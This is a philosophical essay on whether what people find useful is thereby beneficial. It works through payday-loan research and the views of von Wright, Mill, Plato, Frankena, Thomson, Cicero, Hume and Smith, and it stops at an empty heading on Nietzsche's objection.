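# Whether what is useful to people is thereby beneficial, and what the word "useful" implies

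## The argument from usefulness to benefit

A thing is useful if it helps someone achieve an end, and beneficial if it does someone good. People often infer that a tool, a service or a field of research must be doing good because so many people find it useful. Economists make a more careful version of this inference in cost-benefit analysis, a method for comparing policies. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) describes how the method measures people's welfare by whether they get what they prefer, and infers what they prefer from what they are willing to pay.

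Payday loans are an everyday case in which people dispute whether something useful is thereby beneficial. A payday loan is a small, expensive loan due when the borrower's next wages arrive. Americans took out $35 billion in such loans in 2016, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. Somebody whose rent is due a week before payday can get the money from a shop and pay the rent, but the loan may cause problems in the months that follow. *How Borrowers Choose and Repay Payday Loans* (2013), a report from Pew, an American charitable trust, describes many borrowers who ended up overdrawing their bank accounts or borrowing from family and friends, as they could have done instead of taking the loan. The average loan was for $375 over two weeks, but Pew put its actual cost at more than $500 because the average user stays in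 debt for five months.

J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*, a summary from a network of economists who run randomised trials, sets out two sides of the debate over the loans. Both sides can agree that the loans are useful. Defenders argue that they give credit to people who could not otherwise get it in a time of need. Critics argue that they draw vulnerable people into a debt trap, with each new loan paying off the last.

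### Ends, needs and welfare

An end is something a person is trying to bring about or keep, such as having the rent paid, and a means is whatever they use to achieve it. Something is useful when it helps achieve an end that someone has, whatever that end is worth. A crowbar is useful to both a carpenter and a burglar. In this sense, a thing is always useful for some end, so the claim that a loan is useful is incomplete until the speaker says what it is useful for.

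Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in (pleasure, satisfied desires, a list of goods such as health and friendship), but nearly all would agree that illness or crushing debt ordinarily makes a life go worse. A thing is beneficial when it promotes some being's welfare. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called things that are useful but not beneficial "merely useful".

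What a person wants can also differ from what they need. A need is something whose lack would harm the person, whether or not they want it. A man with undiagnosed diabetes, for example, may need insulin but have no desire for it. A borrower who wants $375 by Friday may need it to avoid eviction, or may instead need something else, such as wages that last the month. The borrower's satisfaction on Friday does not show that the loan was beneficial, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

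### The five steps

With these terms in place, the argument from usefulness to benefit runs as follows.

1. Many people use X and call it useful.
2. What people use and call useful serves the ends they use it for.
3. What serves people's ends promotes their welfare.
4. What promotes each user's welfare promotes the welfare of everyone affected.
5. What does so now will still do so once people have come to rely on it.

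Therefore X is beneficial.

Step 1 is a factual claim that a survey or sales figures can establish. The other steps are generalisations. People who argue this way seldom state them and instead go straight from popularity to the conclusion.

Step 2 fails when users misjudge cause and effect. Someone who takes a herbal remedy for a cold and recovers in a week may well call the remedy useful, even though the cold would have gone away just as quickly without it. The borrower in the payday loan example is fairly unlikely to make this mistake, because they can see that the landlord has the money.

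In the case of the loan, the doubtful step is step 3, which moves from ends to welfare. Hausman and McPherson give two reasons to distrust that move: people's preferences are not always self-interested, and false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. Pew found something like these false beliefs among borrowers, who thought the loan a reasonable short-term choice and then expressed surprise and frustration at how long it took to repay. Of these borrowers, 78 percent relied on the lender for accurate information, and the price the lender stated covered only two weeks. Desperation also influenced the choice of 37 percent, and a desperate person may take a loan without any false belief about it. The step can also fail when preferences are not self-interested. A woman who borrows to pay her brother's medical bill achieves her end, but the benefit goes to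 her brother.

Step 4 brings in people who had no part in the choice. One is the relative who covers the borrower's last repayment. Another is the resident of a quiet street, when a navigation app gets a few thousand drivers home sooner by sending them down it.

Step 5 introduces time. A single emergency loan affects a household's budget differently from habitual borrowing, so praise for a first loan is poor evidence about the effects of a fifth. Pew reported that 76 percent of payday loans were renewals or quick re-borrowings.

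The conclusion that X is beneficial is vaguer than the steps that lead to it, because it doesn't specify who benefits, compared with what, or for how long. Showing that borrowers gain from their first payday loan may be important, but it is not enough to show that payday lending does good.

### Entailment or evidence

On a strong reading of the argument, "what" in steps 2 to 5 means "whatever, without exception", so usefulness entails benefit. One counterexample is enough to refute the argument on this reading, and counterexamples are easy to find. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, describes a person who drinks a beverage without knowing that it contains arsenic, and a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for her but continues out of weakness of will. The drink is useful for quenching thirst and the smoker's lighter is useful for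 lighting cigarettes, but neither benefits the person who uses it.

A defender might try to save the strong reading by defining welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which would make step 3 true, or nearly true, by definition. Philosophers disagree about whether any such definition is right. Hausman (2012) argues that satisfying preferences does not constitute well-being even when the preferences are informed and rational, while *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* takes the opposite side. Winning this dispute would help the defender little, because the theory that philosophers defend counts the preferences people would have if they were informed, while the users in step 1 may have read only the lender's poster.

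The weak reading treats usefulness as evidence of benefit, which other facts can outweigh. The fact that many people call something useful is evidence that it is beneficial exactly when they would be more likely to call it useful if it were beneficial than if it were not. The ratio of these two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. If, to use invented numbers, users praise 90 percent of the beneficial things on the market and 60 percent of the rest, the ratio is 1.5. Someone who began at even odds that a product is beneficial should then raise the probability to 60 percent on learning that users praise it. The real ratio could be lower, because things that nobody finds useful tend to disappear from sale, so most of what remains, including harmful things, has satisfied users.

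An argument made of several likely steps is also less likely to hold than any one of them. If each of steps 2 to 5 has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, then all four have about a 66% chance of holding together (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If a step fails, X might still do good in some other way, but the argument would give no reason to think so.

The weak reading is more interesting because the examples of arsenic and cigarettes don't refute it. It is also closer to what people usually mean when they point to a product's popularity, and it makes the argument a question of degree, which observation could in principle settle.

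The question is hard to settle. The test needs a measure of benefit that does not depend on what people choose or praise; otherwise it only compares one measure of use with another. The sample must include harmful things with contented users and good things that people neglect, and the test needs an estimate of how the users would have fared without the things they used. To cover steps 4 and 5, it must also include people other than the users and follow everyone long enough for reliance to develop.

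Philosophers of economics have worked on the problem of the independent measure. As Hersch explains it, Hausman's view is that people's choices are evidence of what promotes their well-being when they have true beliefs about the alternatives, are competent judges of what is good for them, and are aiming at their own good. To tell when these conditions hold without first settling what welfare is, Hausman appeals to platitudes, such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it. On Hersch's charitable reading, an economist checks the conditions in cases where everyone agrees what is good for people, then extends the trust in choices to similar cases where no platitude applies, such as whether to make school uniforms from cotton or polyester.

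Hersch objects that the same platitudes also support other measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy. Where those measures disagree with people's choices, Hausman's account gives no reason to favor the choices. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, adds that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are the best evidence available. Both criticisms weaken any attempt to settle a disputed case by counting users. They are less of a problem for the weak reading, which claims only that use is some evidence of benefit.

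Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and colleagues carried out part of such a test for payday loans in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2021). They offered borrowers an incentive to avoid future borrowing and measured how much the borrowers valued it. *Do payday loans make consumers worse off* (2022), a commentary on the study, reports that borrowers valued the incentive 30 percent more than they would have if they were time consistent and risk neutral. They were in fact averse to risk, which should have lowered their valuation, so the underlying premium was larger still. A time-consistent person wants their later self to make the choices it will in fact make, but these borrowers did not, since they used the loans and would also have paid for help to avoid using them.

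The economists then modelled the borrowers' behaviour and used the model to test common regulations. In the model, a ban on payday loans lowers welfare relative to existing regulation, while limits on repeat borrowing might raise it by speeding up repayment. So a useful thing can benefit its users overall but benefit them less than a restricted version would. This finding depends on the model's standard of welfare, which is the borrower's own long-run preferences. A critic who measured welfare by health or solvency might get a different answer, and the standard does not separately measure the welfare of the borrower's relatives.

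### Mill's case for trusting the user

The best case for the inference starts from what people know about themselves. John Stuart Mill made it in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an adult cares more about his own well-being than anyone else does, close attachments aside, and knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than any onlooker can. Anyone who overrules him has to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people. Those presumptions may be false, and even when they are true, an outsider is likely to misapply them to the individual case. For example, a critic of payday loans may know their average cost without knowing that a particular borrower's landlord won't wait any longer for the rent and that the borrower has a tax refund coming in March.

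Mill relied even more on the record of those who interfere. He thought a majority is often right about harm to others, since it has only to judge its own interests, but that when it judges how another person should live, it consults its own tastes and takes offence at whatever differs from them. He pointed to the Puritans of New England and of Cromwell's England, who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre, and to the laws of his own time that forbade alcohol in nearly half of the United States. Supporters of these measures generally believed they were protecting someone.

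The payday study gives Mill some modern support. Allcott and his colleagues asked 103 experts on payday lending and behavioural economics what to expect, and the experts expected the average borrower to be highly overoptimistic about getting out of debt. The least experienced quarter of borrowers did underestimate how much they would borrow again, but the other three quarters predicted it correctly on average. This is hard to reconcile with the surprise that Pew recorded, unless people were surprised mostly during their early loans.

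Mill's conclusion was about who should decide, and people can have the right to make decisions that turn out badly for them. He wanted friends and neighbours to warn and persuade one another, which would be pointless if people were never wrong about what is good for them. When he links choice to welfare, he claims only that a voluntary choice is evidence that the thing chosen is "desirable, or at the least endurable" to the chooser. This is a very cautious form of the weak reading, since people endure many things that do not benefit them.

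Mill also credits people mainly with knowledge of their own ends and circumstances, and someone can know exactly what they want while being wrong about what the means will do. Mill recognized this, and held that a bystander may pull a man back from a bridge the bystander knows to be unsafe if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, the bystander should warn him and let him choose. For the same reason, Mill allowed the law to require warning labels on poisons. His argument therefore supports step 3 best where users understand the effects of what they use. It does not support step 4, because he limited it to conduct that affects nobody else's interests without their consent.

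Mill was wary of step 5. He held that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, because the person who signs it gives up every later choice, and with it the reason for respecting this one. In his economic writings he argued more generally that the presumption that people judge their own interests well depends on actual experience, especially present experience, and lapses when they bind themselves irrevocably for a distant future. By that standard, a borrower on a tenth loan can judge what the loans do better than a borrower on a first, and the predictions that Allcott and his colleagues collected are consistent with this. An experienced borrower may also say that they want help in stopping.

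## Useful, good of its kind and beneficial

Step 3 of the argument moves from what serves people's ends to what promotes their welfare. This step would be valid if usefulness and benefit were the same, but von Wright explains how they differ in *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, the third chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). He groups the useful with the advantageous and the favourable under "utilitarian goodness", not to be confused with utilitarianism, the moral theory that judges acts by how much happiness they produce. The beneficial is one part of this group, so in his view everything beneficial is also useful.

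He uses ordinary speech as a rough test of whether something is beneficial or merely useful. People say that a holiday or a marriage will do a man good, so these count as beneficial. They would agree that knowing the language of a country he is visiting is a good thing, but they don't normally say it will do him good, so it counts as merely useful.

Useful and beneficial things both favourably affect something else, either by promoting it, which brings a goal nearer, or by protecting it, which keeps the goal from getting further away. They differ in what they affect. Most useful things help somebody reach an end, and von Wright is willing to call any end "a good" simply because somebody wants it. A beneficial thing promotes the good of a being, or its welfare. Exercise is beneficial because it improves the body's health, which is part of the person's welfare.

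Whether everything beneficial is useful depends on what "useful" means. The claim holds on von Wright's account because he counts a being's welfare among the goods that useful things can serve, whether or not anyone is pursuing it. If "useful" means helpful to an end that someone actually has, there are exceptions. Rain benefits a wild oak that nobody has any plans for, and the iodine in seafood benefits villagers who have never heard of iodine. A defender could reply that the villagers want to stay healthy, so the iodine does serve one of their ends, but this reply doesn't apply to the oak. The villagers' case still matters to anyone who measures benefit by asking people what they find useful, because none of the villagers will mention the iodine.

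### A good knife and a useful knife

Being good of its kind differs from being useful or beneficial. Von Wright analyses it in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, the book's second chapter. Some kinds of thing are defined by a purpose. Nothing counts as a hammer unless it can drive nails, and a good hammer drives them well. A knife with a thick, heavy handle can also drive nails. Someone who uses it that way may call it good as a hammer, but this does not make it a good hammer or a good knife.

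A thing doesn't have to be good of its kind to be useful. According to von Wright, people who call something good for a purpose ordinarily mean only that it can serve the purpose, and if they have that purpose, the thing is useful to them. A poor knife is useful to someone who has to cut a rope and has no other knife. An excellent corkscrew, however, is no use in a house without wine.

Whether something is good of its kind depends largely on how it ranks against others of that kind. A person choosing between two knives wants to know which is better, but even the better one may be a poor carving knife, though both can carve meat. A person with an illness first wants to know whether a medicine works at all, and if two medicines both cure the illness, even the worse one does the patient good.

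The ranking depends on what the user wants. In *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, von Wright imagines a man carving meat who calls one knife better than another because it is sharper. His judgment rests partly on the causal claim that the sharper knife cuts more smoothly, which might be false for some materials. It also rests on a connection of meaning, because if he wants the smoothest possible slices, the smoother-cutting knife necessarily serves him better. If he were cutting the pages of a book, sharpness would be no particular advantage. The judgment is still true or false, because he can be mistaken about how the knife cuts.

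Being good of its kind does not depend on anybody's welfare, so a product can be better than all its rivals without benefiting its buyers. The best cigarette lighter on the market, for example, is an excellent lighter even if it does its buyers no good. Some things, however, cannot be ranked within their kind. A good habit is not good as a habit in the way that a good watch is good as a watch, and people who call a habit good usually mean that it benefits the person who has it.

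### Opposites and the neutral zone

The words "useful" and "beneficial" also have different kinds of opposite. For a given purpose, useful and useless are contradictories, because a thing either can serve the purpose or can't. Beneficial and harmful are contraries, meaning that a thing can't be both but can be neither. Von Wright argues that if harming a being were the same as failing to do it good, everything harmless would be beneficial, which is obviously false. A law, for example, can be pointless without hurting anyone.

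Because of this difference, refuting the charge that a product is harmful does not show that it is useful, whereas refuting the charge that it is useless does. A company that proves its vitamin pill is safe, for example, has not proved that the pill does anything for the people who swallow it.

"Harmful" is ambiguous, because people apply it both to what damages someone's welfare and to what gets in the way of someone's plans. For example, a storm that delays a burglary is harmful to the burglar's plans. "Poor" is weaker than either sense of "harmful". A poor medicine still does the patient a little good, and people would call it bad if it made him worse.

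### Effects and welfare

A judgment of usefulness is purely causal. Von Wright's example is a man who wants to become a good runner and wonders whether he should give up smoking. He has to find out how smoking affects runners, and it is irrelevant whether running is worth being good at. The answer is true or false, but it may not hold for another man with a different constitution. General claims about usefulness therefore have to be rough, of the form "for most people in circumstances C, X is good for reaching end E".

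A judgment of benefit has a causal part like this and a second part that von Wright calls axiological, meaning that it concerns value. Someone who has worked out a thing's effects still has to judge how those effects bear on the welfare of the being in question. He says that the relation between the effects and welfare is more like belonging than causation, and he leaves his account of human welfare to a later chapter.

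Two people can agree about every effect of a thing and still disagree about whether it is beneficial. Suppose a new job doubles a woman's income and leaves her too tired to see her friends. Her brother and sister may accept both facts but disagree about whether the job is good for her. More precise figures for her income and hours of sleep might not settle the matter. The dispute over payday loans is easier in one way, because nearly everyone agrees that eviction and months of debt are bad for a borrower. Most of the disagreement is about which of them the loans cause or prevent.

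Judging that something is beneficial also requires a being whose welfare it affects. Von Wright treats the saying that oil is good for a car as a figure of speech, because a car cannot be well or ill, happy or miserable. If the oil serves anybody's good, it serves that of the owner or driver. Only things that have a life, including plants and animals, have a good in the literal sense. Von Wright accepts that families, nations and states have a welfare, as people commonly say, but he leaves open whether it is anything more than the welfare of their members.

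Von Wright returns to the problem in his sixth chapter, *Good and Action*. The same act can be beneficial to one person and harmful to another, and saying so is no contradiction as long as the speaker specifies whom it benefits and whom it harms. He thinks the benefit and the harm could be weighed against each other only from the standpoint of a community's welfare, and he warns that people often misuse appeals to that standpoint. Step 4 of the argument, which moves from each user to everyone affected, needs such a weighing whenever a thing helps some people and hurts others.

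### Three cases

A robber threatens a shopkeeper with a sharp knife and takes the money from the till. The knife is useful to him because it gets him the money. It is also a good knife, though a blunt one would have frightened the shopkeeper just as much. *Good and Action* says that there can be good means to bad ends, because an act's usefulness depends only on its causal relation to the end. Whether the knife is beneficial depends on the person. It harms the shopkeeper. It may benefit the robber if he spends the money on medicine he needs, or harm him if he goes to prison.

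Von Wright's example of something merely useful, a traveller's knowledge of the local language, is less clear than he suggests. He says the language is useful because the tourist will get more out of the journey, but that sounds like a small improvement in the tourist's life. If exercise is beneficial because it improves health, and health is part of welfare, then the language should be beneficial because it improves the holiday, since enjoying a holiday is plausibly part of welfare too. The definition seems to make the language beneficial, whatever people normally call it. A phrase book that helps a tourist find a casino, where he loses his savings, would be a better example of something merely useful.

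In the third case, a man is driving to sign a contract that would bankrupt him when his car breaks down, and the other party gives up waiting. Von Wright observes that people sometimes say it was good for a man that his plan failed, and that whatever ruined the plan was still harmful to it. The breakdown was harmful to the man's end but good for the man. A taxi that got him to the meeting in time would have been useful to him, and he would have been grateful for it that day, but it would have led to his bankruptcy.

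### Vaccines, insulin and courage

A vaccine is harder to classify. It protects welfare by preventing an illness, and von Wright holds that people call a thing merely useful when it protects a being's good rather than promoting it. He uses this to explain why courage and temperance, which keep people out of trouble, count as useful. Wiggins (2009), in *What is the Order Among the Varieties of Goodness*, quotes a later passage from the book in which von Wright says again that people need the virtues and are worse off without them, but that the virtues guard against harm and don't supply any good of their own.

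By von Wright's rule, a drug that cured measles would be beneficial, while a vaccine that prevented it would be merely useful, though almost any parent would prefer the vaccine. Insulin makes the problem worse. A new patient's first doses bring down a dangerously high blood sugar, and von Wright counts making bad better as promoting welfare. Later doses keep the blood sugar from rising again, which is protection. The drug would therefore be beneficial in the first week and merely useful for the rest of the patient's life.

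The rule also creates a problem for his account of morally good acts, which he bases on the beneficial. In his first version, in *Good and Action*, an act is morally good if it does good to at least one being and harms none. (He later revises this to take account of intentions.) Mill's bystander, who pulls a man back from an unsafe bridge, protects him from a fall. If protection is not a benefit, the rescue does nobody any good. According to Jakola, a commentator on von Wright, the basic idea is that a good act promotes or protects the good of some being, and this wording covers the rescue.

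Von Wright could reply that he is describing how people talk, and that they don't naturally call courage beneficial. He seems to be right about that, but another explanation is that people mostly use "beneficial" for things they take or undergo, such as a medicine, a holiday or a course of exercise. Courage is a trait a person has, and the natural phrase for traits is "good to have". This would explain why people readily call a vaccine beneficial but hesitate over courage, though both are protective.

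It is simpler to count protection as one way of promoting welfare. A thing then benefits a being if the being's life goes better with it than it would have without it. A vaccinated child who stays as healthy as before has benefited if she would otherwise have caught measles. Such benefits are easy to miss because people have no memory of an illness they avoided. People may well praise cures more warmly than preventives, even where preventives do more good.

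### Plato's correction

Plato drew a similar distinction more than two thousand years earlier in *Hippias Major* (here in Harold North Fowler's 1926 translation). Socrates and Hippias, a celebrated travelling teacher, try to say what the beautiful is. The Greek word, *kalon*, also covers what is fine or admirable. Socrates suggests that the beautiful is the useful. He calls eyes beautiful when they can see and bodies beautiful when they are suited to running or wrestling, and he says the same of useful ships, tools, customs and laws. He explains usefulness as power, since a thing is useful for whatever it has the power to accomplish. Hippias is delighted and adds that political power is the most beautiful thing of all.

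Socrates then says that people could not do bad things without the power to do them, and that from childhood on they do many more bad things than good, often involuntarily. So some useful things are useful for doing something bad, and Hippias refuses to call those beautiful. He limits the proposal to things that are powerful and useful for good. Socrates points out that these are the beneficial things.

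Socrates and Hippias also reject the amended definition, that beauty is the beneficial. The beneficial is a cause of good, and a cause differs from its effect as a father differs from his son. Socrates infers that the beautiful would not be good, nor the good beautiful, and neither man can accept that. The inference is weak, because a cause and its effect can both be good, just as a father and son can both be tall. It also concerns only beauty, so it doesn't affect the distinction between the useful and the useful for good, which rests on the observation that people have the power to do bad things.

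The word "involuntarily" matters because some of the people Socrates has in mind may have decent ends and bring about something bad by mistake. A warning against wicked purposes would therefore not be enough to ensure that what is useful is beneficial.

In the *Meno*, Socrates lists health, strength, beauty and wealth as things that benefit people, and Meno agrees that the same things sometimes harm them. Whether they benefit or harm a person depends on whether he uses them rightly. The same is true of qualities of character. Boldness, for example, does a man good if he has sense, but otherwise harms him. Socrates concludes that the benefit of everything else depends on wisdom, and that virtue, which is always beneficial, must be wholly or partly wisdom.

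That conclusion is probably too strong. Rain does an oak good though the oak has no wisdom, and good health usually helps fools too. But a weaker version is enough to show that a thing need not be beneficial just because things of its type generally are. Wealth generally benefits people, but a particular inheritance may still ruin the heir. We would expect such exceptions to von Wright's rough generalisations, which are about most people in certain circumstances. The passage also counts against his remark about the word "beneficial", at least in Greek, because Socrates calls sensible courage *ōphelimon*, the same word he uses in the *Hippias Major* for what is useful for good.

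### Frankena's and Thomson's lists

In *Ethics*, the philosopher William Frankena (1973) makes a similar division. Someone who says that a stick would make a good lever is calling it good because it is useful for a purpose, whether or not the purpose is good. Frankena calls this utility value. Someone who says that it is a good idea to see the dentist twice a year is calling the visits good as a means to a good end, which he calls extrinsic value.

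Extrinsic value resembles von Wright's notion of benefit but is wider, because the good end need not be anyone's welfare. If knowledge is good in itself, a telescope that reveals a distant galaxy has extrinsic value even if the discovery improves nobody's life. A thing could therefore be worth having without being beneficial. Von Wright separates a stick that will do as a lever from a lever that is good of its kind, but Frankena's notion of utility does not distinguish them.

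The term "instrumental" can also mislead, because philosophers use it in different senses. Frankena calls something "instrumentally good" if it is good as a means to a good end, while von Wright uses "instrumental goodness" for tools that serve their purpose well, whatever the purpose. A robber's sharp knife is instrumentally good in von Wright's sense, but in Frankena's sense only if the robbery leads to something good.

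Frankena also lists things that are good in themselves, things that are good because they are rewarding to contemplate, such as paintings, and things that are good as parts of a good life. The same thing can be good in one way and bad in another, as a visit to the dentist is good as a means and bad in itself. He advises finding out on what ground a speaker is calling something good, and thinks a listener should first take an unqualified "good" to mean good on the whole. This makes "good" a risky word in arguments about usefulness, because a salesman who says "it's good" and means that it works may leave his customer thinking that it is good on the whole.

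Thomson (1999), in *Goodness and Advice*, goes further and denies that anything is good, full stop. A thing may be a good fountain pen, good for use in making cheesecake or good for Alfred, or it may taste good. A person may be good at chess or morally good. If all these things shared one property of goodness, it should make sense to ask whether St Francis was better than chocolate, and it doesn't. In an earlier paper, *On Some Ways in Which A Thing Can be Good*, Thomson (1992) credits von Wright with the idea of studying these ways of being good. She divides them more finely than he does, because he wanted a list of forms that do not reduce to one another and she includes some that do.

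Whether something is good of its kind and whether it is good for someone depend on different facts. Thomson says that a good fountain pen must be sturdy and leakproof, have a smooth nib, and hold enough ink for several pages. Hot lemonade is good for Alfred, who has a sore throat, if it will make him feel better. If he also has an ulcer, the lemonade may be bad for him. It may be excellent lemonade in both cases, and testing it would not reveal the ulcer.

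Thomson separates being good from being popular even in matters of taste. Many people like the taste of strawberry Kool-Aid, and it sells very well, but Thomson says it does not taste good. Many readers will be less sure than she is that anyone can be wrong about this. Her view of the lemonade is easier to accept, because the drinker's liking it clearly doesn't settle whether it is good for him.

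Thomson's main targets are the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that goodness is a single property shared by all good things, and any theory that ranks acts by how good they make the world. If she is right, Frankena's notion of extrinsic value as "a means to what is good" is also incomplete until someone says in what way the end is good. Her objection does not apply to von Wright's notion of benefit, since what is beneficial is good for some being. Those who side with Moore can keep Frankena's wider notion. On either view, "good for use in doing something" and "good for someone" are different claims, and evidence for the first is not automatically evidence for the second.

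### The use of use

Thomson remarks in the 1992 paper that a thing can inherit goodness from what it causes, though she doubts that it can inherit any from what causes it. The goodness of a useful thing comes from its effects. A hammer is worth having because of what people can make with it. If nothing they made were worth having, the hammer's usefulness would give nobody a reason to want it.

In *Between past and future*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt objects to justifying everything by its usefulness, because thinking in terms of means and ends turns every end, once reached, into the means to a new one. SuperSummary's *The Human Condition*, a study guide to Arendt's 1958 book, illustrates this with a chair. A carpenter uses a hammer and some wood to make the chair, which is then a means of sitting down and will eventually be scrap wood for something else. Arendt says this process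 raises a question from the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, "And what is the use of use?", which no utilitarian thinking can answer.

She is too quick if she means the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. They named happiness as the final end, and would have told Lessing that useful things are worth having because they make people happy and that happiness needs no further use. Their critics may think this answer is wrong, but it does end the series. Her objection has more force against people who defend each thing by its usefulness for the next and never say what the last one is for. Suppose a firm buys software to speed up its reports so that managers can hold more reviews, which they need to commission better reports. The software is useful at every stage, but it is still an open question whether anyone should want the reports.

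A justification has to stop at something that people have reason to want for itself. In von Wright's scheme, the useful becomes beneficial when the series leads to the good of some being. Frankena allows the series to stop at other things, such as knowledge, if they are good in themselves. He also takes up the American philosopher John Dewey's point that most of what people do is good or bad in itself as well as in its results. If the carpenter enjoys making the chair, for example, the work has some value before anyone uses the chair.

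Wiggins offers a reason why people call useful things good. He develops Aristotle's conjecture that the different uses of "good" depend on one central case by adding von Wright's suggestion that this case is a being that fares well. People would then call tools good because of how tools relate to faring well, much as they call a diet healthy because of how it relates to health. Wiggins thinks this works fairly well for usefulness and the goodness of instruments, but less neatly for pleasure and moral goodness. He adds that only some relations count, since a medical professor is not healthy just because he lectures on health. If Wiggins is right, usefulness in general counts as a kind of goodness because of its connection with living well, but that connection can be missing in a particular case, as it is for the tourist whose phrase book led him to the casino.

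## Whether the word "useful" expresses moral approval

Calling something useful usually sounds like praise. If von Wright is right that a judgment of usefulness is purely causal, it is not obvious why, since "flammable" also describes what a thing can do but doesn't sound like praise. Approval may be part of what "useful" means, or hearers may supply it themselves. This matters for the argument from usefulness to benefit, because if approval were part of the meaning, a critic who agreed that payday loans are useful would already have conceded something in their favour.

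### Cicero and the merchant at Rhodes

The Roman statesman Cicero, in his treatise on duty, *De Officiis* (here in Walter Miller's 1913 translation), held that nothing is truly useful unless it is morally right. Miller translates *utile*, the useful, as "the expedient". In the second book, Cicero complains that people have gradually corrupted the word, until they accept that a thing may be useful without being honourable (*honestum*). He could think of no more pernicious doctrine. In the third, he reports that Socrates used to curse whoever first separated the useful from the honourable.

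Cicero argues that nothing agrees with nature as well as what is useful, and nothing is as contrary to nature as what is dishonourable, so nothing can be both useful and dishonourable. An opponent would deny that everything useful agrees with nature. Cicero also argues that moral goodness is either the only good or a good that outweighs all others, and that whatever is good is useful. This shows at most that honourable acts are useful, not that useful acts are honourable. If moral goodness only outweighs other goods, money is still a good, and a theft can still be useful for getting it.

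Cicero tests his view with the case of an honest merchant who brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine, when food prices are very high. On the voyage, the merchant passed other grain ships bound for the island. The Rhodians don't know these ships are coming, and the price will fall if he tells them. Cicero asks whether the merchant should tell them or keep quiet and sell for as much as he can get.

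Cicero gives the arguments to two Stoic philosophers, Diogenes of Babylon and his pupil Antipater. Diogenes holds that a seller must not lie and must declare any defects the law requires, but may get the best price he can. His merchant charges no more than his competitors and asks whom he has wronged. Antipater replies that people have a duty to serve society, so the merchant must not hide from his fellow men that relief is close at hand. Diogenes answers that not telling is different from concealing. He isn't telling Antipater about the nature of the gods either, though knowing that would be worth more to Antipater than knowing the price of wheat. He adds that if fellowship required people to give up every advantage, they would have to give things away instead of selling them. Čelkytė, in *The Stoics and Economic Rationality*, notes that there is no evidence of Stoic treatises on household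 management, so this exchange is an unusual record of how Stoics thought about trade.

Cicero sides with Antipater. He says silence becomes concealment when a man tries to keep others from learning what it is in their interest to know, for his own profit. People would call such a man shifty, sly and underhand, and Cicero asks whether it isn't inexpedient to earn so many reproaches.

A merchant whom nobody found out would escape the reproaches. Cicero's deeper answer is that wrongdoing corrupts the wrongdoer, which he calls the heaviest penalty of all. If so, the silence may do the merchant more harm than good, but it would still get him the higher price. Cicero calls this gain the appearance of expediency, though the money is real, and so brings back the distinction he wanted to abolish between what is expedient and what is right. In another of his stories, the Athenians use this distinction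 without difficulty. Aristides tells their assembly that a secret plan to burn the Spartan fleet is highly expedient but not at all right, and they reject it without asking what it is.

### Hume on whose interest

David Hume explained the link between usefulness and approval by psychology, not by the correct use of the word "useful". In *Why Utility pleases*, the fifth section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he takes it as an observed fact that people approve of what is useful. For example, anyone who knows a little about navigation prefers a ship with a wide, swelling prow to one built with perfect geometrical regularity, because the first will sail better. Hume then asks, "But, useful? For what? For some body's interest, surely. Whose interest then?"

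When people approve of a trait as useful, the interest it serves can't be only their own. They praise generous deeds from distant countries and centuries, which bring them nothing, and they admire a brave act by an enemy, which may harm them. Hume treats these cases as a crucial experiment, since approval continues even where it goes against private interest. He says usefulness is only a tendency towards an end, and a means cannot please someone who is indifferent to the end. He concludes that people must care, at least a little, about the happiness of those whom a useful character serves.

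On this explanation, "useful" can sound like praise even if its meaning doesn't include approval. The speaker reports a tendency, and the hearer approves out of sympathy with the people who gain. Someone without that sympathy would approve of different things. Hume mentions Timon of Athens, who hated mankind and embraced the young politician Alcibiades because he expected him to bring calamity on the Athenians. Timon could have praised Alcibiades as useful for that reason.

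Hume also explains why words of praise tend to follow the general interest. If each person praised only what served himself, people could hardly understand one another, so they judge from a common point of view, much as they allow for distance when they judge an object's size. But the community they have in mind may be small. In a note, Hume observes that people judge a statesman by the good he does his own country and disregard the damage he does to its rivals. Similarly, a general whom his countrymen rightly call useful may do great harm across the border. Such praise is therefore weak support for step 4 of the argument, which requires counting everyone affected.

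In another note, Hume says people call one peach tree better than another because it bears more or better fruit. They would say the same in a year when snails ate the peaches, since they are judging the tree's tendency. This is sensible after one bad year, but it would be less sensible after ten years without fruit, even if the owner still blamed snails.

### Smith's watches and tweezer-cases

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), agreed with Hume that useful things please people by reminding them of the comfort they will bring. But he thought he was the first to notice that people often care more about a device's fitness for its purpose than about the purpose. In one of his examples, a man finds the chairs standing in the middle of his room and puts them back against the wall to clear the floor. This takes more trouble than the disorder would have caused him, and he then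 probably sits down on one of them. Another man sells a watch that loses two minutes a day and pays fifty guineas for one that loses less than a minute in a fortnight, though he may be no more punctual than anyone else. Others ruin themselves buying "trinkets of frivolous utility".

Smith finds the same taste in ambition and politics. A poor man's son admires the carriages and servants of the rich, wears himself out to get them, and learns in old age that they give no more peace of mind than a tweezer-case does. Smith compares riches to enormous machines that keep off the summer shower but not the winter storm. He doesn't altogether regret that people are deceived about wealth, because the deception keeps them working, and the rich man's luxuries provide a living for the people who make them even though they do little for him. In politics, he says, public-spirited people generally support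 road repairs less out of sympathy for the wagon drivers than because they like to see a system run smoothly.

If Smith is right, some of people's approval of useful things is closer to taste than to morality. An engineer can admire the design of an enemy torpedo without having a view on whether it should sink the ship. Hume might reply that the watch-lover has acquired a new end, owning a perfect watch. On either account, such praise is poor evidence of benefit. Someone who spends a weekend setting up software to save five minutes a month may sincerely call it useful, but may really be enjoying how well it works.

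### Nietzsche's objection

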